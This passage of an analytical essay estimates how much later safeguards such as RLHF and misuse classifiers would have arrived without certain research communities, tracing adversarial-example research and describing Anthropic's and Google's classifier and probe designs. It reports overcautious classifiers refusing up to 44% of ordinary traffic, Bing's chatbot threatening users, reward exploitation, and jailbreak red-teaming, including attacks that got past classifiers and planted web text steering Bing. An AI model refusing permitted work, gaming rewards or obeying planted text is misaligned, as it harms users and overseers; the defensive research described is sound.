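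For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a judge first thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody else would have built a misuse classifier by 2024. The judge then writes three detailed histories in which this happens. In the first, companies settle for lists of forbidden words; in the second, false alarms drive customers away; and in the third, companies sell only to businesses and see no need for a classifier. Each history seems about 15% likely, so the total rises to 45%, although the judge has learned no new facts. To catch this error, the judge should divide 100% among all the histories, including those in which somebody does build the classifier, and justify any change from the original 20% with evidence from the documents.

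The fourth step is to record forecasts now and score them later. For a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, such as a monitor that works on models whose reasoning people can't read, forecasters can say which group will build it first, when, and how long the next group will take. Broader forecasts are useful too, such as the one about academia that Gavin Leech published in 2020. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% to something that happened scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64.

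Nobody can check when a result would have appeared without the group that published it first. The closest evidence is the date a second group reached the same result, but once the first group publishes, the second can copy the result or drop the project. This problem is smallest when the second group was already working in secret or had nearly finished. Even so, forecasters who repeatedly expect a rival to match a result within six months, when it takes three years, should also lengthen their estimates of past delays.

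### What happened when researchers really disappeared

We can also look at cases in which researchers disappeared for reasons unrelated to how their work was going. Economists have studied three kinds of such cases.

- **Sudden deaths.** Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the co-authors of 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. They compared them with similar co-authors of stars who lived. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, applied the same idea to research fields, using 452 deaths.
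- **Dismissals.** From 1933, the Nazi government expelled Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. In several papers, the economist Fabian Waldinger compared departments that lost many scientists with departments that lost few or none.
- **Emigration.** After the Soviet Union collapsed, roughly a tenth of its mathematicians left. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Which Peers Matter?*, compared mathematicians who stayed behind according to how many co-authors, colleagues and competitors they had lost.

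People who had worked directly with the missing researchers usually became less productive. After a star scientist died, co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The fall was greatest among those who worked on similar topics, which suggests that losing the star's ideas mattered more than losing their company. Soviet mathematicians also published less after losing very able co-authors. Losing colleagues who simply worked in the same department mattered less. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no sign that German scientists became less productive when colleagues in their department were dismissed, even outstanding ones.

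Outsiders, however, often filled the gap. When a star died, former collaborators published much less in the star's field, but papers by other scientists increased by more than 8%. Within five years, this increase offset the drop in the collaborators' output. Many of the new authors had not worked in the field before. They drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Newcomers seem to have stayed away while the star was alive, and they remained cautious afterwards where the star's allies still controlled funding or journals. This suggests that a strong group's presence may lower its rivals' arrival rates.

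The Soviet case supports the same conclusion. Mathematicians who stayed behind tended to publish more if many of their competitors had left. In a 2012 paper, Borjas and Doran found that after the emigrants arrived in America, American mathematicians whose topics overlapped most with Soviet ones published less, and some left research. The emigrants' work made up for the loss, but there was no sign that it greatly increased the total amount of mathematics. This is probably because the number of university posts and journal pages hardly changed. If so, losing some researchers may set a field back less than their publication lists suggest, as long as the posts remain and good candidates are available to fill them.

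German universities could not find equally good people to fill their vacant posts. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger found that losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss was still visible in 1980. Allied bombing of the buildings reduced output less, and only temporarily. Departments that lost stars did especially badly because stars attract other good scientists. This is consistent with Waldinger's finding that the remaining scientists worked as well as before. The departments fell behind because they had lost good scientists and could not attract equally good ones.

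These losses also harmed students. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger followed doctoral students in mathematics and found that when the quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation lower, a student's chance of eventually becoming a full professor fell by about 10 percentage points. For safeguards, lost training may be the easiest loss to miss, because a robustness group that never published a usable filter might still have trained the engineer who built one at a company eight years later.

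### From lost output to a late safeguard

These studies measure papers and citations, but we want the date of a particular invention. To estimate that date, we have to assume how much work the invention takes. Suppose that a safeguard requires six years of a field's work at its normal pace, and that people's work simply adds up. The figures are invented, except for the five-year recovery in the last row, which comes from the study of star scientists' deaths.

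| What happens to the field | Time until the safeguard | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Output falls by 8% and stays there | 6.5 years | 6 months |
| Output falls by 60% and stays there | 15 years | 9 years |
| Output falls by 60%, then returns to normal after five years | 9 years | 3 years |

The delay grows faster than the loss. A 60% fall is 7.5 times as large as an 8% fall but delays the safeguard about 17 times as long, so we can't multiply the effect of one scientist's death by the number of people in a community. The bottom row shows how much the delay depends on whether newcomers arrive. The evidence on this comes from fields that lost a single leader, where newcomers could still read the leader's papers, hire the leader's students and apply to the same funders. Newcomers would have had far less to build on if a whole community had been missing since 2016.

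The German and Soviet cases are closer in scale, but most of the people involved kept working. A physicist dismissed from Göttingen who found a post in America could still contribute to physics, so the decline of the German department overstates how much the dismissals delayed discoveries worldwide. The specification for academic ML safety removes the topic but keeps the researchers, and none of the three cases tests that directly. Researchers who stayed in machine learning could also have returned to the topic quickly once companies wanted misuse classifiers, unlike people who had died or left the profession.

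The two communities also differ in who could have replaced them. American life scientists who entered a field after its star scientist died already had laboratories and could apply to a large public funder. Academic ML safety had a similar pool of potential replacements, because thousands of machine-learning researchers had the skills to work on robustness. The alignment community had fewer, particularly before 2020, when few people outside it shared its concerns. The five-year recovery is therefore a better starting point for academic ML safety than for alignment research, where it is probably too short for the period before companies had their own reasons to do the work.

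## Worked example: reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is a good technique for trying out the whole procedure. Its developers published nearly every step, university groups worked on the same problem at the same time, and in 2023 one of its inventors argued in public about how soon others would have developed it without him.

### From scored agents to chatbots

According to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), an early agent in the 1990s learned to use advice that people wrote in a programming language. From 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin developed a simpler method called TAMER. A person scores an agent's actions, and the agent learns to predict the scores. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score.

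Other academics asked people for comparisons instead of scores. In 2011 and 2012, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag trained agents on people's preferences between whole attempts at a task. Aaron Wilson and two colleagues used comparisons of short segments in 2012, though a computer program made the judgments in place of a person. By 2012 universities had the basic method: show people examples of behaviour, ask which they preferred, estimate a reward from the answers and use it to improve the agent. But it worked only on small problems, such as simulated machines with four degrees of freedom, and researchers had to choose by hand which features of the behaviour counted.

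Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the recipe work with deep neural networks. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and its paper acknowledges that the algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network assigns a reward to every moment. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips, the network predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability

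e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the person's choices, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to increase the predicted reward. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ones that had access to the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers also had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies never ended.

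The most important result may have been the low cost. Christiano later wrote that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. In the Atari experiments, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

Three months later, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the Texas method to deep networks. The team came from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Texas. With 15 minutes of human scoring, their agent learned to play Atari Bowling better than people, and often better than its own trainer. It needed a few thousand steps of play, compared with about ten million steps in a simulator for Christiano's method.

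Warnell and colleagues cite the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, but their own project was probably well under way when that paper appeared. They were continuing a nine-year-old line of work, they used scores instead of comparisons, and three months is a short time to start and finish such a project. If they were already well under way, removing the alignment community would have delayed deep learning from human feedback, at least for games, by only a few months.

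The move to language took longer. Christiano tried a prototype with an older kind of language model in mid-2017, but the results didn't look good enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, finally published one in September 2019. They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text. The model then trained on the reward

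R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the continuation and r the reward model's score. The last term compares the probability of y under the model in training, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ. It penalises the new model for drifting into text that the original would rarely produce, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, a model can get high scores from the reward model by producing nonsense.

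After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. Summaries were harder, and even with 60,000 labels the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because the labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In 2020 the same team published better summaries, and Christiano thought the method was then ready for products.

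Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to the requests of OpenAI's customers. Hired labellers wrote good answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labellers then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the researchers trained the model further with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.

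The evidence that InstructGPT was safer is weaker than the evidence that people liked it. When the answer should have come entirely from a given text, InstructGPT's output contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022.

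By 2026, developers combined training on human preferences with other methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook Lambert still updates, describes how developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Many train a separate specialist model for each skill and then teach a single model to imitate them all. DeepSeek V4 had more than ten such specialists. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that trains the main model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. But Lambert still considers preference training a core stage that developers can't easily do without.

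### The other ways to get there

Instruction tuning on written examples grew out of ordinary research on natural language processing and needed neither reinforcement learning nor the alignment community. Researchers had begun to write every task, from translation to answering questions, as text input and text output, which let them train one model on many tasks. Google's FLAN and a public research project's T0 were both trained this way in 2021, and could then follow instructions for tasks they had not been trained on.

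Ouyang and colleagues tested how well public datasets could substitute for data from OpenAI's labellers. They trained one version of GPT-3 on the FLAN collection and another on T0, then compared both with a baseline trained only on the labellers' written answers. The FLAN version beat the baseline 30% of the time and the T0 version 27%, while InstructGPT beat it 73% of the time. The public datasets did badly because they consisted of academic exercises, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

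The baseline is a fairer guide to what a company would have done without RLHF, since any company can pay people to write good answers to its customers' requests. OpenAI had already put models of this kind on its public interface. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the baseline's by a large margin, but we don't know whether the baseline would have done much worse at preventing harm.

Google used a different method for its dialogue model LaMDA (2022). Raters judged the model's replies for quality and safety, and Google trained the model to predict those judgements. For each new message, the system generated several replies, discarded any with a low predicted safety score and sent the best remaining one. This does much of what RLHF does, but requires generating extra replies.

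University researchers were also close to RLHF itself. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI list several earlier systems that learned from people's reactions. Julia Kreutzer and colleagues trained translation models on human ratings in 2018. Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained a dialogue model on signs of approval in users' conversations, and the OpenAI team took the idea of the drift penalty from their work. Most importantly, Florian Böhm and colleagues, a university group, published a summarisation system in 2019 that learned a reward from human evaluations and optimised it with reinforcement learning. The OpenAI team, which calls this concurrent work, used much larger language models and a wider range of tasks, but the central idea was the same.

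### Christiano and Habryka

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against people in the alignment community who thought it had done more harm than good. They worried that it made AI products more profitable and so hastened dangerous ones, and that it hid problems without solving them.

Christiano replied that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits. He argued that imitation worked nearly as well and that cruder fixes could handle the obvious problems. As RLHF became more valuable, he said, somebody else would be more certain to develop it. He had always thought somebody would develop it eventually.

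Christiano still thought the early start had been worthwhile because it allowed later work such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and training them requires the same machinery as RLHF. Researchers also can't observe how RLHF fails until somebody has built it. When a commenter objected that work others would have done anyway makes no difference, he answered that making things happen sooner is the main effect anyone has in science and engineering.

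However, he conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well with GPT-3 and seemed to work only with later models. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. The early start therefore left a good deal of spare time, so researchers could have begun some of the next steps later without finishing any later.

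Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for the alignment community, disagreed about how easily others would have done the same work. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. By his count, a year and a half had passed between the two releases, and Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on building capable models that had set up RLHF. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

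Habryka's argument needs two corrections. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so the gap was about 29 months, which makes the lack of competitors more striking. But DeepMind had used RLHF in two systems in 2022, GopherCite and Sparrow, both in Lambert's history. These systems don't show that an unconnected company would have used RLHF, because DeepMind researchers had helped write the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who led the first language project at OpenAI, had since moved to DeepMind. Habryka's claim still holds if we limit it to companies without such links.

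Christiano also pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so Christiano expected that he would have done the same thing or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. The dispute is partly about who belongs to the alignment community. If Schulman does, removing the community also removes the person most likely to have done its work in its absence.

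### How good was the substitute?

The two men also disagreed about what the existing models showed. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning and its successor, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded mostly because its chat interface was free and simple and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

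Other people in the discussion were less sure. One had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive but thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Another suggested that the two training methods might produce equally good answers most of the time and still differ in how often they produced terrible ones. The frequency of terrible answers matters a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot and to anyone interested in safeguards.

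The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. OpenAI may have used different underlying data for the newer model. The supervised training of text-davinci-002 included model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so it already used human feedback, just without reinforcement learning. A small gap between the models suggests that the reinforcement learning was easy to replace, but it doesn't show that a company could have done without people's judgements.

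In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took this as evidence for his side. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained the chatbot with supervised learning alone, which would make it an example of the best substitute for RLHF, and Habryka thought it was too badly behaved to sell. He was willing to bet that it would still fail much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training.

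The reply was that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly. Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, even though neither used RLHF. Bing also searched the web, so hostile users could also manipulate it by planting text for it to find. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the model. If Microsoft did skip RLHF, as was guessed, Bing shows that a company can release a poor product without it, but not that a careful company would have.

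Lambert's account of what happened next supports Habryka's view on quality. In 2023, many companies believed instruction tuning was enough, and Lambert says those that adopted RLHF early ended up ahead. By late 2023, developers needed some form of preference training to release a competitive model. But this judgement concerns overall quality, and it covers direct preference optimisation as well as RLHF proper.

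Both positions can imply a short delay. If Christiano was right that imitation works nearly as well, companies already had most of the protection. If Habryka was right that RLHF was worth billions of dollars, companies had a strong reason to find it once their own chatbots started to misbehave. A long delay requires both that the substitutes were bad and that companies were slow to find anything better. The doubts Lambert describes make this more plausible than it sounds, since many companies hesitated even after OpenAI had told them what it used.

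### Faster AI and later safeguards

Much of the argument was about how much RLHF had sped up AI, rather than how much later the safeguard would otherwise have arrived. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT, which many other people's work made possible, had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

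They based their estimates on investment. Habryka thought ChatGPT had added $10 billion to AI investment, or 2–5% of the $200–500 billion he estimated for 2023. Christiano thought an increase of this size might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Habryka multiplied this effect by three to five because he expected the money to go more directly into general AI, and added something for the race ChatGPT had started between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his figures imply that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

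Christiano at first objected that if every event of this size were credited with $10 billion, the total would exceed all the variation in AI investment. He later noted that the squares of independent influences add up, rather than the influences themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent influences could each account for $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

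All these figures describe C, the date when models become dangerous. Even if they are all correct, we still don't know how long companies would have gone without RLHF or an equivalent.

### Estimating the delay

We estimate the delay in two scenarios. In the first, we remove the alignment community from the start of 2015, the year Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the second, we remove university research on reinforcement learning from the start of 2008. In both, OpenAI, DeepMind and the other companies still exist, Schulman keeps his job, and everyone who remains can react to the change.

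The paper milestone is the first paper on a general-purpose language model trained by reinforcement learning on learned human preferences, published in September 2019. The deployment milestone is the first public model with that training or a substitute that serves the same purpose. OpenAI reached it in November 2022 with text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT.

No source gives the inputs below. They are judgements for illustration, chosen to cover the range of views in the dispute.

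| Assumption | Community removed | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average further wait for the paper | Alignment | 6 months | 18 months | 48 months |
| | Academic reinforcement learning | 12 months | 36 months | 72 months |
| Chance that a substitute would have done the job | Alignment | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| | Academic reinforcement learning | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Average further wait once companies need the method | Either | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |

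Removing academic reinforcement learning would have delayed the paper longer, because companies would have had to develop more of the algorithms and train their own specialists. Removing only the university work on human feedback would probably have delayed it much less, because the formula that turns preferences into rewards comes from a 1952 statistics paper and Christiano had his own reasons to look for a way to use it.

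Without reinforcement learning researchers, however, substitutes are more likely to be good enough, because alignment researchers could still have collected preferences and trained a reward model. They could then have trained the main model to imitate its highest-scoring answers, which needs no reinforcement learning. Developers do use this method, called rejection sampling.

The eight-month figure in the fast column is based on Meta, which released Llama 2 with RLHF less than eight months after ChatGPT. Meta had OpenAI's published method to work from, so a company without a published method would probably have needed longer.

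The paper also had slack. OpenAI took 38 months to get from the 2019 paper to ChatGPT, partly because it was still building better language models. If a company in a hurry could have done it in 14 months, the paper could have come 24 months late without delaying deployment. With the constant arrival rates used earlier, the chance that the paper would have come later than that is e^(−24/m), where m is the average wait in months. The expected delay to deployment is then

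(1 − q) × e^(−24/m) × k

where q is the chance that a substitute would have done the job and k is the average further wait once companies need the method.

| Result | Community removed | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected delay to the paper | Alignment | 6 months | 18 months | 48 months |
| | Academic reinforcement learning | 12 months | 36 months | 72 months |
| Expected delay to deployment | Alignment | 1 day | 1.6 months | 13 months |
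| | Academic reinforcement learning | 3 days | 1.8 months | 10 months |

Removing academic reinforcement learning delays the paper more than removing the alignment community does in every column. For deployment, the two delays are nearly equal, and removing the alignment community causes the longer one only under the slow assumptions. The differences are far too small to support a ranking, given how rough the inputs are.

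The averages for deployment also combine uneven outcomes. The middle column implies a 13% chance that the alignment community's absence would have caused a delay, with an average length of one year if there is one. In the slow column, the chance is 55% and the average length is two years.

### What moves the result

The next table starts from the middle column for the alignment community and changes one assumption at a time. It also varies the slack from 36 months down to 12.

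| Assumption changed | Expected delay with the faster value | Expected delay with the slower value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the paper | 3 days | 3.6 months |
| Chance that a substitute would have done the job | 19 days | 2.8 months |
| Further wait once companies need the method | 1.1 months | 3.2 months |
| Slack | 24 days | 3.1 months |

The wait for the paper affects the result most, mainly because a short wait almost eliminates the delay. Each slower value alone roughly doubles the delay, so it takes several of them together to raise it from 1.6 months to more than a year. The choice of milestone matters more than any of these assumptions, since the middle estimate is 18 months for the paper and less than two months for deployment.

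Habryka's observation about competitors gives some evidence about the wait. If companies without links to OpenAI would have taken six months on average to develop RLHF, the chance that none of them would have managed it in the 29 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is less than 1%. With an average wait of 18 months the chance is 20%, and with 48 months it is 55%. This is strong evidence against a six-month wait for companies, but weaker evidence against one for researchers in general, because Böhm's university group had already published something similar. OpenAI's lead may also have discouraged competitors, and some may have worked on RLHF without saying so.

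The slow column also has a weakness, because two of its assumptions are in tension. If substitutes were as bad as Habryka believed, companies would have had more reason to look for something better, so they would probably have needed less than 24 months. If they had needed eight, the expected delay would fall from 13 months to 4.4. The alignment community's absence seems most likely to have delayed deployment by two to five months and the paper by one and a half to four years.

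Subtracting the acceleration of AI from the safeguard's delay gives the delay relative to capability only if both figures come from the same view of the world. Christiano's view roughly matches the fast column, in which the safeguard comes a day late and dangerous models come a few days late, so the world is no more exposed than before. Habryka's view is closer to the slow column, in which the safeguard comes about 57 weeks late. Even if we attribute his whole 8 to 16 weeks of acceleration to RLHF, the world is exposed for 41 to 49 weeks longer. Combining Habryka's acceleration with the middle column's seven-week delay would mix two views, because it assumes that RLHF was vital to the boom in AI investment and also fairly easy to replace. That mix would lead us to conclude that the alignment community had left the world more exposed by developing RLHF.

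Company records could narrow the range further. Google had the money, the language models and thousands of rated conversations by 2021, but trained LaMDA without reinforcement learning. Without the alignment community, the wait for RLHF would probably have been long if Google's researchers had considered the method and rejected it as too expensive or unstable, but short if they already had a working prototype that was sitting unused.

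## Worked example: robustness research and misuse classifiers

Among today's safeguards, academic ML safety has the strongest claim to credit for the classifiers that block dangerous requests even when users disguise them. University researchers had been studying deliberately misleading inputs for about twenty years when Anthropic put the first strong classifiers of this kind into public use in May 2025. The company was releasing Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

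### Two discoveries of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few changes of wording could get a spam email past a simple filter while keeping the email readable. Many researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be safer. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked one such classifier, which detected malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the files, and they had no rigorous explanation for the low success rate.

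Battista Biggio and his colleagues at the University of Cagliari suspected that the attack was too weak. They worked with Šrndić and Laskov on a stronger one, and *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013) showed that neural networks were vulnerable too. A few months later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues, several of them at Google, published *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would make a network misread a picture. They expected obvious changes to the object or its background, but people could hardly see the changes they found.

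Biggio's group and Szegedy's both discovered adversarial examples, but unlike the two groups behind sparse autoencoders, they started from different questions. That makes their case much better evidence that a discovery didn't depend on any one community. If either group had been absent, the discovery would probably have come only a few months later.

Adversarial training, the first general defence, followed quickly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added altered images to a network's training data. In its usual form, the method chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise the average of

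max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label and L the network's error. The network trains on the worst small change the developers can find for each image. All three researchers worked at Google.

Our counterfactual removes academic ML safety only from January 2016 onward. Adversarial examples and adversarial training both predate that, so companies would still have had them.

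### What universities added after 2016

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel later proposed a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which was to check the probability a network gives to its top answer. If that probability is low, the input may be unlike anything in the training data. The method needs no extra training, and the paper also set standard tests for comparing later methods. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the method was still hard to beat as a general-purpose baseline five years later. More specialised methods did beat it on images. In one test, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) cut the share of unfamiliar images that a network wrongly accepted from 34.7%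 to 4.3%, while the network still accepted 95% of familiar ones.

Researchers also learned how to test a defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and eight co-authors from universities and companies asked anyone proposing a defence to say what the attacker wants and knows. Someone who wants to stop spammers from fooling a particular filter needs very different tests from someone who wants to know the worst case for a self-driving car.

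But most of the field was still studying tiny changes to images. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) objected that such tests leave out much of what a real attacker can do. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, urged researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks that defenders don't know about in advance. This changed in 2023, after chatbots gave researchers an obvious target. A team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University showed that a program could find jailbreaks automatically, and that some also worked on commercial models.

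### The other lines of descent

Companies had their own reasons to classify hostile inputs, and they didn't need academic research to learn that attackers adapt, because they saw it happen with spam filters. Spam filters were among the first uses of machine learning in computer security and, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the first that people attacked. When spammers began hiding their text inside pictures in 2005, filter makers responded with software that could read it. Spammers then added visual noise, and the filter makers trained new classifiers on the pictures themselves.

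Content moderation contributed more to today's misuse classifiers than robustness research did. By 2021, website owners could use Google's Perspective API to score comments for toxicity, or Amazon's Rekognition to find offensive images. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the text classifier that OpenAI built before ChatGPT. The team defined forbidden content, checked the quality of human labels, and searched real traffic for rare cases worth labelling. The classifier covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Weapons of mass destruction were not among its main categories, which suggests that ordinary product work had produced the method by 2022 but had not yet given anyone a reason to apply it to these weapons.

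Company red teams, which attack their employer's models, supplied examples of what a classifier had to catch. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to generate attacks on another. Perez later helped supervise Anthropic's work on classifiers.

### How Anthropic's classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The paper calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document that describes Claude's values. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, while purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The team then translates, rewords and disguises these requests and answers, and adds automatically generated attacks and many harmless conversations.

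Two classifiers learn from this material. One scores the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the main model writes it. The system cuts the answer off if its score gets too high. If attackers find a new subject or disguise, the team can update the list and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

The researchers cared most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. They invited 405 people to look for one that worked on a prototype and offered up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, so the company could not have sold it.

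A more practical version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, faced only automated attacks. These succeeded 86% of the time against the model's safety training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers led to extra refusals in 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19, and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. Human attackers had therefore tested only a version that was too impractical to sell. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper reports none, so the jailbreak was most likely found in a public challenge held after that paper came out.

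*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successors to these classifiers. Attackers had found ways past classifiers that judged the request and the answer separately, so the team trained a single "exchange" classifier to judge each answer together with its request. This was safer but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, the team added a cheaper classifier that screens exchanges first and passes only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

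In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, which works on the main model's own activations. If a is the list of activations at some point in the conversation, the probe estimates the chance that the exchange is harmful as

p = σ(w·a + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, the team averages the unconverted score over 16 tokens (words or parts of words), so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

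| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is certain, but the other improvements are less so. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions. At the first generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none if attempts are independent. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in false refusals, based on comparing the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the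 first-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third.

Google described a similar design in the same month, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now uses such probes in Gemini. Their first probes worked on short prompts but failed on long ones, where averaging the scores can hide a small amount of harmful text. Using the highest score instead of the average helped. A probe combined with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

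### What passed from universities into the product

Few of the methods came from academic ML safety. Kramár and colleagues trace the practice of running a classifier that needs little compute before one that needs more to a 2001 computer vision paper by Viola and Jones. They trace linear probes to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who were at the University of Montreal in 2016 but wanted to understand a network's layers rather than defend the network. Anthropic says its probes build on its interpretability research. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the work on probe methods, was also the lead author of one of the two 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders, so the alignment community has a better claim to credit for the probes.

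The closest academic precursor to these classifiers is adversarial training, since Anthropic trains them on disguised requests much as Goodfellow trained his network on altered images. That idea would still have existed without the research community removed in this example, and spam companies also retrained their filters on new spam. Anomaly detection contributed less than its subject suggests, because Anthropic's classifiers are trained on examples of forbidden content, and a request for help with a weapon need not be unusual for a model trained on much of the internet.

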